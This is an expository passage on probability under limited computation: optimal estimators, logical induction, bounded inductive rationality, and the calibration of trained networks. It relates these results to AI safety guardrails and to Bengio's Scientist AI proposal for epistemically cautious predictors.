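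At the first two levels, a predictor of size proportional to s/ε² can always pass tests that are circuits of size s, however complicated the truth is. This result needs no assumption about one-way functions. The predictor has to get nearly all the answers right if they are easy enough for the tests to check, and it may hedge only where the tests can't detect it. At the upper two levels, the predictor may have to be far larger than the tests. Under plausible assumptions, its size can't be bounded by any fixed power of the tests' size and 1/ε. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should be able to query a risk-scoring program, since a flawed program can pass much more easily if auditors see only its past predictions.

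The factor of 1/ε², which is 10,000 when ε is 1%, weakens the claim that a hedged answer is the best possible with a given amount of computation. The theory guarantees that a predictor of a given size can do about as well as any much smaller predictor, but it doesn't prove that a particular network makes the best use of its own computation.

### Probabilities for decision problems

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, develops a parallel theory with squared error (the Brier score) in place of log loss. The starting example is a bet on whether the licence plate number 7614829 is prime, with a friend offering 10 to 1 that it is composite. Based on the prime number theorem and quick checks for the divisors 2, 3 and 5, the chance that it is prime is about 22%, well above the 9% needed to break even. The number is 271 × 28,099, so the bet loses, but taking it was sensible for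 someone doing mental arithmetic.

An estimator is optimal for a given distribution of questions if no other fast algorithm beats its average squared error on that distribution by more than a negligible amount. For suitable hard-core bits, the constant 1/2 is an optimal estimator.

In probability theory, the best estimate of a quantity given some information is its conditional expectation, and the error of this estimate is uncorrelated with everything that can be computed from the information. Similarly, the error of an optimal estimator P is nearly uncorrelated with everything that can be computed *quickly* from the question. Suppose some fast function S, with values between −1 and 1, had a correlation of c with this error, meaning that the average of S times (P minus the truth) is c. Then P − cS would also be fast, and its average squared error would be lower than P's by at least c². No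 fast predictor can do noticeably better than an optimal estimator, so c must be close to zero.

Much of the usual behaviour of probabilities follows. Kosoy shows that:

- Optimal estimators are calibrated, provided the questions that get a given range of forecasts aren't too rare.
- If two properties can't both hold, the sum of their estimates is a good estimate for "one or the other".
- Dividing the estimate for "A and B" by the estimate for B gives a good estimate of A given B, unless B is too rare.
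- Estimates multiply for some pairs of properties where knowing one is of no use to a fast algorithm trying to predict the other.

The last point allows a kind of independence that wouldn't exist for an unlimited reasoner, for whom every probability here would be 0 or 1.

An optimal estimator in a slightly looser sense exists for every problem if the algorithm may use a short hint that depends only on the size of the question and the time allowed. The hint is the best short program for that size and time, and the result doesn't say how to find it. Kosoy gives an explicit estimator for cases where a fast algorithm can generate sample questions along with unbiased estimates of their answers. The estimator generates many samples, runs every program up to a certain length on them for a limited time, and uses the program with the lowest squared error. This is an idealised form of training on self-made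 examples. It is practical only for very short programs, because the number of programs to try doubles with each extra bit of length.

### Where the guarantee ends

These results concern what happens as questions get longer, and imply little about questions of any particular length. If x has 40 binary digits, trying every possibility takes about a trillion evaluations of f, which an ordinary computer can finish within a day for a simple function. A predictor with that much time shouldn't answer 50%. The same search for 256 digits is infeasible for any computer.

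The results also depend on where the questions come from. Goldreich and Levin's theorem covers any distribution of x on which f is hard to invert, but people often pick strings from distributions on which f is easier to invert. For example, if x is one of a million common passwords, a fast predictor can try them all.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P and NP are different, which is also unproven. Without this assumption, the conclusion reverses. Arnon and colleagues cite a 1990 result of Impagliazzo and Levin, which implies that if fast algorithms could invert every easily computed function on average, there would be a fast next-token sampler for every distribution that a fast program can produce. For most practical questions, there isn't even a conditional proof that a fast predictor can't do better. When a guardrail gives a program a 2% chance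 of doing damage, we usually have no theorem for deciding whether 2% is the best a fast predictor could do or a sign that this one is weak.

Even where the hedged answer is the best for every fast outsider, somebody may know the truth. Whoever picks x can quickly compute f(x) and the hard-core bit. In an example that Arnon and colleagues discuss, a model that writes from left to right can't produce a random large number followed by its prime factors unless factoring is easy, but a person can choose the primes first and multiply them. People who set such questions could win money from a predictor that accepted bets at the odds implied by its own probabilities. The friend in Kosoy's licence plate example is harmless only because the friend has no special gift for arithmetic and has probably never seen the car before. Otherwise the offer of a bet would itself be evidence about the answer.

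A new algorithm can also suddenly make the best available answer a poor one. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, that solves certain problems about structured lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) in quasi-polynomial time, which grows only a little faster than the fixed powers of the input size that count as fast here. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, a panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), found that the algorithm doesn't break the lattice-based US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but the panel expects the attack to improve.

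The guarantee is about averages over many questions and has no meaning for a single one, because for any particular f(x) and r, one of the two trivial programs "always answer yes" and "always answer no" is right. Kosoy's theory avoids this problem by working with a distribution of questions. It leaves aside sentences such as "there are no odd perfect numbers" (a perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors), which belong to no obvious distribution. Nobody knows how long it would take to settle this one, and if it is true, checking numbers one by one will never confirm it.

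## Logical uncertainty and logical induction

Many mathematicians would say that odd perfect numbers probably don't exist. Standard probability theory doesn't allow that "probably" if the question has a proof or a disproof. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. A provable sentence follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrate this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, a perfect Bayesian must be certain of it before doing any arithmetic.

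Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. The laws of probability also rule out the sensible estimate of 22% in Kosoy's licence plate example, where they allow only 0.

The usual defence of the probability laws doesn't help with logical uncertainty. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that anyone who breaks these laws will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money in every possible outcome. But only logically possible outcomes count. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) recounts the philosopher Ellery Eells's point that a bookmaker can therefore make a Dutch book by knowing just one logical fact that the other person doesn't. By this standard, everyone who hasn't worked out all of mathematics is irrational.

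### Probabilities that change through thought alone

I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950 and proposed weaker rules for reasoners with limited time. He later used the term "dynamic probabilities" for estimates that thinking can change without any new observation. A chess player who studies a position for another five minutes may go from 60% to 80% confident that White is winning, although no piece has moved. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, explains that such estimates can't be expected to obey the ordinary laws of probability because obeying them takes computation. For example, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, but a reasoner has to discover the implication before it can apply this rule.

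Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that reasoners need not follow this law until they have proved the implication. That removes the contradiction but doesn't settle what they should believe in the meantime, so someone who hasn't computed the 87,653rd digit of π could still assign a 99% probability to its being 7. In the same year, Leonard Savage asked for a theory under which people give unexamined claims a probability that matches how often similar claims are true, which for this digit would be 10%.

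Logicians instead described the beliefs a reasoner might hold after thinking forever. Haim Gaifman made this precise in 1964. For a theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, a coherent distribution gives probability 1 to every theorem. It also gives "A or B" the sum of the probabilities of A and B whenever the theory proves that A and B can't both be true. Gaifman showed that each such distribution is a weighted mixture of the ways to label every sentence true or false consistently with the theory. Only sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute can get a probability between 0 and 1.

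Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that a coherent distribution can't represent computational uncertainty. Peano arithmetic proves the output of every program that eventually halts, so the distribution gives each of those outputs probability 1, however long the program takes to run.

No program can compute a coherent distribution, either. Suppose a program could do so to within 0.1, and let S be the sentence "the program's estimate for S is below 0.5". (Logicians have standard ways to build sentences that refer to themselves.) Running the program settles S, so the axioms prove or refute it. If the estimate is below 0.5, S is a theorem and its probability should be 1. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, S is refutable and its probability should be 0. Either way, the estimate is off by at least 0.5, which contradicts the assumption that it is within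 0.1.

A program can still approach a coherent distribution by revising its estimates forever. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, argue that this is of little use because nobody knows at any finite stage how close the current estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Scientists do rely on statistical methods that are exact only for infinitely large samples, but they know roughly how fast those methods improve as the sample grows, and they have no such rate here.

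Mercier and colleagues also show that no program can compute coherent probabilities that satisfy a natural further rule, Gaifman's condition. It requires the probability that some number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. Suppose no odd perfect number exists. Each number can be checked by calculation, so the probability that the first n include an odd perfect number is 0 for every n. Under the condition, the probability that any exists must then be 0 too, even if there is no proof. The condition forces the probability of every sentence of arithmetic to equal its truth value. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, no formula of arithmetic can define those values, so no program can compute them.

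Coherence in the limit also allows a program to assign any probability, however absurd, to the output of a long computation until it has run the computation. *Inductive Coherence* therefore adds conditions on the estimates themselves. Suppose a fast program lists sentences in groups of three, and exactly one sentence in each group is provably true. The probabilities assigned to the nth group in round n must then add up to 1, with an error that shrinks to zero as n grows, even if the shortest proofs are far too long to find by then. The same follows for larger groups, such as the ten possible values of a distant digit of π. But the conditions don't require each of the ten values to get a probability of about 10%.

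### Beliefs as market prices

Logical induction replaces the list of conditions with a single one about betting. Every sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and a price of 30 cents stands for a probability of 30%. On day n:

1. A slow theorem prover publishes everything it has proved so far, such as all theorems with proofs of up to n characters.
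2. Each trader, which is a program, chooses its orders. It must do so in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The number of shares it buys or sells may depend on the day's prices but has to change gradually as they change.
3. The market sets a price for every sentence and trades with everyone at that price.

Many sentences are still unsettled, so Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every combination of truth values that fits the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its losses never exceed some fixed limit in any of these combinations, while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

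Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day t, the trader exploits the market, because it risks less than t/2 dollars before then and gains 50 cents a day from then on. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B alone, a trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents pays $5 for a portfolio that is certain to be worth at least $10.

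Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. In a market with only one trader, the algorithm can run the trader, which is a program, to see what it would order at any set of prices. The algorithm raises the price of a share the trader would buy and lowers the price of one it would sell. Because the trader's orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices at which it would make no trades, except perhaps buying at $1 or selling at $0, neither of which can earn a profit. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these that the trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, and so at most $1 in total.

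To resist every efficient trader, the algorithm combines them into one. It lists them all, shrinks each one's orders so that its losses can't exceed a budget, and adds the orders together with smaller and smaller weights. The weighted budgets total $2, which caps the traders' combined losses, so if any one trader could gain without limit, the combination would too. But the market's prices keep the combination's gains below $1.

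The rule that orders must change gradually also handles sentences like S, such as "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today". If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, no price would be stable. If orders change gradually, a trader who buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between.

### A sequence that nobody has computed yet

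Suppose a program produces a long sequence of bits, 10% of which are 1s, and the theorem prover doesn't work out the nth bit until day 2^n. Suppose also that the bits are pseudorandom for the traders, meaning that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an endless series of positions where 1s are more or less common than 10%. The cryptographic functions described earlier would produce such bits.

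If the market keeps offering "the nth bit is 1" at 7 cents on day n, a trader can buy one share, wait for the theorem prover to settle it, and then buy another. The shares pay 10 cents on average, so the trader gains an average of 3 cents per purchase and never holds more than one unsettled share. It can lose only a finite amount to early bad luck, and its gains eventually pass any limit. If the market charges 13 cents, a trader can make the same gain by selling. A logical inductor can therefore be off by 3 cents, or any other fixed amount, on only finitely many days. The price of the nth bit on day n approaches 10 cents long before the theorem prover reaches that bit, and moves to $0 or $1 only later.

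The hedged answer is correct here, but the market may take a very long time to reach it. A trader following this strategy from day 2 buys on days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, then not again until day 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. Until then, it can do very little to correct a bad price.

Now suppose somebody notices that all the 1s are in even positions, so that 20% of the bits there are 1s. The bits are then no longer pseudorandom. Checking whether n is even takes almost no time, so a trader can buy at 10 cents on even days and sell at 10 cents on odd days. The market avoids exploitation only if its prices approach 20 cents on even days and 0 on odd ones. These prices lower the average log loss from 0.47 bits to 0.36, much as dividing by 2 did for the primes.

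Under the logical induction criterion, a spread-out price therefore lasts only while no efficient trader can improve on it. This criterion is stricter about hedging than log loss with a penalty for each step of computation, since that penalty can justify passing up a small improvement. Traders in the market face no such penalty as long as they stay within the time limit, so even an edge of a hundredth of a cent per share earns unlimited profits if it lasts. They may use their time however they like, including to generate and test candidate answers. When a trader gains, its budget grows, so it can place larger orders and its method has more influence on the price.

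### What a logical inductor learns

The same kind of argument proves many other guarantees. In each case, if the market failed to learn a pattern, some efficient trader could make unlimited profits.

If a fast program generates a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and this can be proved from the axioms for each input by running the program, but not for all inputs at once. A logical inductor eventually gives nearly 100% probability to "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, possibly long before the theorem prover can run the program on that input. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan stated many results without proof, and someone in Hardy's position who had verified enough of them would begin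 to trust the rest.

Logical inductors also learn how sentences constrain one another. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, and a fast program can list the groups, the inductor's prices for the seven sentences in a group will eventually add up to about $3, even if nobody can tell which three are true.

The calibration guarantee applies only when the fraction of true sentences converges. Among all the sentences priced at about 80 cents on the day the market first has to price them, the fraction that is true converges to 80% if it converges at all, but it may never do so. Suppose one distant digit of π determines whether a sentence is true, another determines the next ten sentences together, another the next hundred, and so on. The right price for each sentence is 50 cents. But at the end of each cluster, that cluster contains about 90% of all the sentences so far, and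 its sentences are either all true or all false, so a sensible forecaster looks badly calibrated almost all the time.

The result is stronger when feedback is better. If an efficient method picks out an infinite sequence of sentences, and the truth of each can be worked out before the next forecast is due, then the average difference between price and truth on that sequence shrinks to zero. This resembles the multicalibration described earlier, with efficiently chosen sequences of sentences in place of subgroups of patients.

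Finally, if the axioms can neither prove nor refute the sentence "no odd perfect number exists", its price settles strictly between $0 and $1. If the price sank towards $0, a trader with $1 could buy one share when it fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. The trader could collect any number of shares this way, each of which could still turn out to be worth $1, and could never lose more than the original dollar.

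### What the guarantees leave out

All these results describe what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. A logical inductor could set every price to 0 on day 23, for example. The criterion therefore does not restrict the forecasts on any single day.

There is also no general way to calculate how long the learning takes. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin and calculate a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were provable. We could then search for a proof of a sentence and, at the same time, for a day on which its price was too low for the sentence to be provable. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1, so one of the two searches would always succeed. That would give us a method for deciding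 whether any given sentence is provable, and no such method exists.

The algorithm is also extremely slow. It tries sets of prices one after another and checks each against every combination of truth values for the sentences that the traders want to trade. For 100 sentences, this can mean about 10^30 combinations for each set of prices. In the example with the pseudorandom bits, efficient traders can't force a better price than 10 cents, but the algorithm could often have computed the bit in the time it took to set that price. A predictor that imitated this algorithm would therefore save no computation by hedging.

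Users also cannot direct a logical inductor to work on a particular question. If a guardrail needs to know whether one program will delete a database, the algorithm has no mechanism for focusing its computation on that program. It does not address which step to take next, a question central to the work on choosing computations. *ARCHES* adds that the theory gives no upper bound on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimate of how much computation a given task will take.

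Garrabrant and colleagues concede most of this and say they don't intend logical inductors for practical use. They compare them to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which no computer can carry out but which resembles practical methods that combine the predictions of many simple models. Logical induction is still used as a theoretical model. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, applies it to games between programs that can read each other's code. Some of these programs cooperate only if they can prove within a fixed budget that the other will cooperate, so they treat a nearly finished proof the same as no proof. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to the opponent cooperating and revise it as more theorems are proved.

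### Choosing instead of pricing

A logical inductor has beliefs but makes no decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a related theory for agents that have to act. Its example is a choice between a guaranteed 60 cents and an option that pays $1 if the binary digit of π in position 10^100 is a 1, and nothing otherwise. Bayesian decision theory recommends only that the agent compute the digit and choose accordingly, which is probably infeasible. If nobody can predict such digits better than chance, taking the 60 cents is reasonable.

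In their theory, an agent faces an endless series of choices. Each time, it picks an option, estimates its reward and then sees the reward it actually gets. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. Oesterheld and colleagues count an agent as boundedly rational if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates don't exceed its actual rewards on average.
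- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent expects again and again without end, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. The rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent must repeatedly choose between a remote digit of π and a guaranteed amount x, which varies. The hypothesis "take x and expect x" is always right, so the agent must come to expect at least x. The hypothesis "take the digit and expect 49 cents" earns slightly more than 49 cents on average, as long as the agent's choice of when to test it doesn't depend on the digits. The same holds for 49.9 cents, and for any other amount below 50. The agent must therefore come to expect at least 50 cents or x, whichever is larger, and since it can't keep overestimating, it must earn that much too. If it can't predict the digits, it can do so only by taking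 the digit when x is below 50 cents and taking x when x is above 50 cents.

As in the market, this hedge lasts only until a listed hypothesis does better. Suppose x is always 60 cents, and one hypothesis can compute the digits quickly. When the digit is 1, it recommends the digit and promises $1. Otherwise it recommends the 60 cents. If half the digits are 1s, it earns 80 cents on average and never breaks a promise, so the agent must also average at least 80 cents.

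A trader in the market finds out whether a sentence is true when the theorem prover proves or disproves it, but an agent that learns by trying options sees only the reward for the option it picked. To test a hypothesis that falsely promises $1 from the digit, the agent must give up a guaranteed 60 cents. It must run such tests infinitely often, though they can become very rare.

The theory can also handle choices whose payoffs depend on the agent's own behaviour. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed 50 cents or choose a second option that pays $1 if the agent's program would take the 50 cents, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know which option it was going to take and would do better to take the other, which is a contradiction. An agent that is boundedly rational in the theory's sense learns to take the 50 cents and to expect 50 cents.

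Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that an agent meeting their conditions will eventually bet at even odds on remote digits of π but need not do so at first. They also say that no theory can determine what odds we should accept today on a single open problem, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

### The odds on the Unique Games Conjecture

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, was an open problem of this kind for more than twenty years. Suppose each node in a network must get one of a fixed set of colours, and each link has a rule that matches every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by picking a colour for one node and following the links. Khot conjectured that if the best colouring breaks even a tiny fraction of the rules, then with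 enough colours, even finding one that obeys 1% of the rules is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. The Simons Foundation's *Approximately Hard* explains that computer scientists were surprised to find that the conjecture would settle how well computers can approximate many other problems, some of which seem to have little to do with colouring networks.

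Expert opinion stayed divided. *Truth vs Proof*, a 2012 post on Windows on Theory, a blog run by complexity theorists, said that the hard cases might exist and eventually be found, but also described what would follow if the conjecture were false and a whole family of related problems were much easier than NP-hard ones. Two well-known results gave evidence on the question, one against the conjecture and one for it. In 2010, Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found an algorithm for the colouring problem that is much faster than trying every colouring, and in 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed the proof of a weaker version of the conjecture. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the full conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described on his blog that month.

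A coherent distribution would have given the conjecture a probability of 1 all along. It is much harder to say what a person should have believed in 2012. Someone who said 60% that year has a log loss of 0.74 bits, and someone who said 95% has a loss of 0.07, but one question isn't enough to tell which of them was better calibrated. The logical induction criterion doesn't settle this either. A market that priced the conjecture at 1 cent every day from 2002 until the proof appeared could still be a logical inductor, because the criterion allows mispricing on finitely many days.

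The theory is more useful for checking whether someone's opinions are consistent. Max-Cut is the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Researchers had proved by the mid-2000s that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, it is NP-hard to do better on Max-Cut than the best known fast method. Suppose a forecaster in 2012 gave the conjecture 60% but gave this hardness claim only 50%. A trader who knew only that the first implies the second could sell the forecaster a share of the conjecture for 60 cents, buy a share of the Max-Cut claim for 50 cents and keep the 10 cents. If the conjecture turned out to be true, the $1 payouts on the two shares would cancel out. If it turned out to be false, the trader would owe nothing and might still collect $1 on Max-Cut.

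## Whether trained networks give calibrated answers when they cannot compute

Developers train a neural network rather than constructing an optimal estimator or a logical inductor. They start with random weights and repeatedly adjust them slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss on a batch of examples, which is called stochastic gradient descent. The best network of a given size may hedge well on questions it can't work out, but training may stop at a different network.

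### When lower loss brings calibration

The user guide for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, has claimed that logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it directly minimizes log loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. Half of all statements are true, and each statement comes with a number x, which is uniformly distributed between −3 and 1 for false statements and between −1 and 3 for true ones. The right forecast is therefore 0% when x is below −1, 50% when x is between −1 and 1, and 100% when x is above 1.

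Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to this staircase. The curve with the lowest log loss gives 75% at x = 0.76, where half the statements are true, and 85% at x = 1.2, where all of them are. Its average loss is 0.61 bits per question. A lookup table that changed forecasts below 19% to 0%, those above 81% to 100%, and the rest to 50% would cut this to 0.50. The model could also have given 50% every time, which is perfectly calibrated, but its loss would then be 1 bit per question, so minimizing log loss does not produce that solution.

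The lookup table works because the error is visible in the forecasts alone. Błasiok and colleagues turn this into a theorem: if no simple adjustment of a predictor's outputs can lower its loss by much, the predictor is close to calibrated. A simple adjustment here adds a correction to each forecast, and the correction may not change faster than the forecast itself. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error, which is the largest average value of (outcome − forecast) × w(forecast), where w can be any function with values between −1 and 1 and a slope of at most 1. For squared loss, they prove that

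(smooth calibration error)² ≤ largest gain from a simple adjustment ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

The first inequality follows from the argument used for Kosoy's optimal estimators, except that the correction here depends only on the forecast, rather than on anything that is quick to compute from the question.

The version for log loss adjusts the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which a network usually computes just before converting it to a probability p. If simple adjustments can reduce the loss by no more than 0.0003 bits per question, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. If they can reduce it by 0.03 bits, the error can be as large as 0.1. These figures match those for a predictor with a 1% or a 10% edge, because in both cases the loss curve is flat near its lowest point. Log loss therefore penalizes small calibration errors only weakly.

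The usual measure, expected calibration error, compares each forecast with how often the statements given that forecast are true. It can change sharply when forecasts change slightly. Suppose half the statements are true, and a predictor gives 51% to every true one and 49% to every false one. Its expected calibration error is 0.49, but its smooth calibration error is only about 0.005, because moving every forecast one point, to 50%, would make it perfectly calibrated. A network can therefore count as nearly calibrated under the theorem even though small differences between its forecasts reveal every answer.

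#### Does training reach this point?

Błasiok and colleagues offer some reasons to think trained networks are often calibrated. If a simple adjustment to a network's outputs would noticeably lower its loss on new data, the developers could add a few layers to make that adjustment and train further. They also analyze idealized training that minimizes squared loss plus λ times a measure of the network's complexity. They prove that if a simple adjustment never adds more than 1 to the complexity, it can't lower the squared loss by more than λ, and the smooth calibration error is at most √λ. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) gives a related guarantee for training on a finite sample with a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

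Calibration depends on the loss on new data, but training lowers the loss on the training examples. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain why image classifiers from around 2017 were poorly calibrated, while recent ones are often well calibrated without any correction. The older classifiers had typically trained on small datasets until they fitted every example, and recent ones see far more data. The explanation is plausible but informal. The theorem covers only yes-or-no outcomes, and nobody has proved that stochastic gradient descent on a realistic network ends at a calibrated predictor.

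### Queries that the guarantee misses

Gopalan and Hu point out that calibration holds on average over a whole population, so a predictor can be calibrated overall and badly wrong about a small group of patients. The same can happen with hard questions. Suppose a network is 90% confident in its answers to many questions, and 1% of these need a computation that it can't perform. If it gets half of those right and 90.4% of the others, it is right on 90% of all the questions. It is then calibrated overall but overconfident on the questions it can't work out. Adjusting its outputs wouldn't correct this, because every question received the same forecast. The overconfidence adds only about 0.007 bits to the average loss.

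*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a partial answer. It shows that for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n, the network with n nodes that has the lowest squared loss has a multicalibration error of at most √α on every group that a smaller network with k nodes can recognize. If the error on some group were larger, attaching the smaller network to correct the forecasts for that group would give a slightly larger network whose loss is lower by at least α. The loss can't fall below 0, so this can happen at only a limited number of sizes.

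Here the error on a group is its miscalibration times its share of all questions. In the example, the network's confidence on the hard questions is 40 points too high, but these questions make up only 1% of the group, so their error is 0.004. Detecting an error that small requires α to be about 0.000016. With k = 1,000, the theorem then excludes up to 63 million network sizes, so it may give no guarantee for a network with fewer than 63 million nodes. Adding a small penalty for each additional node removes these exceptions, although the networks must still be large compared with k/α. The theorem also concerns the best network of each size, and Błasiok and colleagues warn against reading it as a claim that ordinary training automatically produces fairness.

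A harder limit is that this kind of guarantee covers only groups of questions that a small network can recognize. A simple circuit can pick out questions about whether a 40-digit number is prime, so a well-trained network should learn to hedge on them. But if a guardrail can tell harmful programs from harmless ones only by tracing their execution, the guarantee can offer at most calibration on the programs as a whole.

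These guarantees hold only for the distribution of questions on which the loss is measured. A network might learn to give random 40-digit numbers a 1.09% probability of being prime. If a user then submitted numbers from a program that generates encryption keys, and half of those numbers were prime, the network's average log loss would be 3.27 bits, more than three times the loss from always answering 50%. A network that ran a primality test would be just as accurate on these numbers as on random ones.

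### Two ways to miss by one bit

Even within one distribution, the training objective can determine whether a network hedges or becomes overconfident. Suppose a network must give probabilities for two yes-or-no answers, and its design forces it to treat them as independent. If both answers are no half the time and both are yes the other half, no network of this design can represent their joint distribution.

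Ordinary training minimizes the network's log loss on samples, each of which is (0,0) or (1,1). The network does best by giving each answer a 1/2 probability of being 1. Every pair then has probability 1/4, so the loss is 2 bits per pair. The true distribution has an entropy of 1 bit, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the network is 1 bit.

When there are no samples, only a way to score any proposed pair by its true probability, a common approach is to let the network propose pairs and minimize the reverse divergence, which is the average over its proposals of log₂(network's probability ÷ true probability). Putting any probability on (0,1) or (1,0) makes this infinite, because their true probability is zero. If its two answers are independent, the network can avoid both pairs only by putting all its probability on (0,0) or all of it on (1,1). The chosen pair has true probability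 1/2, so the reverse divergence is again exactly 1 bit.

| Training minimizes | Probability given to "1" for each answer | Divergence from truth to network | Divergence from network to truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss on samples | 1/2 | 1 bit | infinite |
| Reverse divergence on its own proposals | 0 for both, or 1 for both | infinite | 1 bit |

The network has the same limitation in both rows, but with log loss it hedges and is calibrated on each answer, while with the reverse divergence it is certain of each answer and wrong half the time. The reverse divergence also makes the network overconfident when no pair has probability zero. If the truth gives 49% to each matching pair and 1% to each mismatched one, minimizing the reverse divergence leads the network to put about 98% on one value for each answer, the same value for both, when the right figure is 50%.

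Log loss doesn't give a perfect result here either. The hedging network would imply a 50% probability that the two answers are the same, although they always are. A network can therefore be calibrated on single statements but not on combinations of them.

#### Theories that training never finds

Nobody has a dataset of theories drawn from the Bayesian posterior, but anyone who can compute a theory's prior probability and how well it predicts the data can score it. In their 2025 Scientist AI plan, Bengio and colleagues propose training a network on these scores with methods such as GFlowNets, whose loss is zero on every theory only if the network's distribution is exactly right. The network can also learn from theories it didn't propose, so it needn't collapse onto one answer as in the two-bit example. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that training can still miss a whole mode, meaning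 a cluster of high-probability theories. They compare the task to finding all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter, since no one can be sure that none is missing without visiting every spot.

*Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* explains why omitting the right theory is the most dangerous kind of error. A network that includes a wrong theory may be too cautious and reject a harmless action, but one that omits the right theory may confidently call a harmful action safe. Sampling from the network doesn't reveal the omission, because the network almost never generates the missing theory. Suppose two theories fit the evidence equally well, and one gives an action a 40% chance of causing harm while the other gives 0. The right estimate is 20%, but a network that had found only the second theory would give 0. A margin of error based on the network's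 errors on the theories it had found could also be narrow, so a guardrail's safety margin set this way could be too small.

As remedies, Bengio proposes drawing some theories from a separate generator that explores more widely and making sure the system considers every theory people have published. The network could then miss only theories that humans have also missed. That is a substantial improvement, but it helps least with hazards that nobody has thought of.

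Limited computation also tilts the posterior towards theories that are easy to use. Bengio and colleagues note that a network will underestimate how well a theory fits the data if working out the theory's predictions takes too much computation. Suppose theory A, after a long calculation, correctly predicts all ten of a set of yes-or-no measurements. Theory B needs no calculation, gives 80% to one answer for each measurement, and is right on eight. If the two start out equally likely, the exact posterior for A is 99.3%. A network that can't do the calculation has to hedge at 50% on each of A's predictions, which lowers the posterior for A to 12.7%. That figure is reasonable for someone who doesn't know what A predicts, and can even be calibrated over many such comparisons, but it is far from the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues see a useful side to this, since it explains why chemists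 rely on approximate theories for large molecules instead of solving the equations of quantum physics.

### Epistemic caution

Bengio and colleagues (2026) define the safeguard they want from a trained Predictor in terms of a level ρ. If ρ is 10%, the Predictor fails on a query when it gives a probability above 95% but the exact posterior is below 90%, or a probability below 5% but the exact posterior is above 10%. In general, it fails when its probability is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 and the exact posterior is more than ρ away from the same end. A Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ between 0 and 1, the share of such failures among the queries it will face shrinks to zero as training compute grows.

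This differs from calibration. A predictor that always gives 50% never fails at any level, however little it has computed. The calibrated answer of 1.09% for a random 40-digit number fails at ρ = 10% whenever the number is prime, because the exact posterior is then 1. But calibration does limit how often such failures happen. On questions with a definite answer, fewer than 5% of the statements that a calibrated predictor puts below 5% are true, and fewer than 5% of those it puts above 95% are false. Its share of failures at ρ = 10% is therefore below 5% at any level of compute, so calibration with finite compute gives a weak form of caution.

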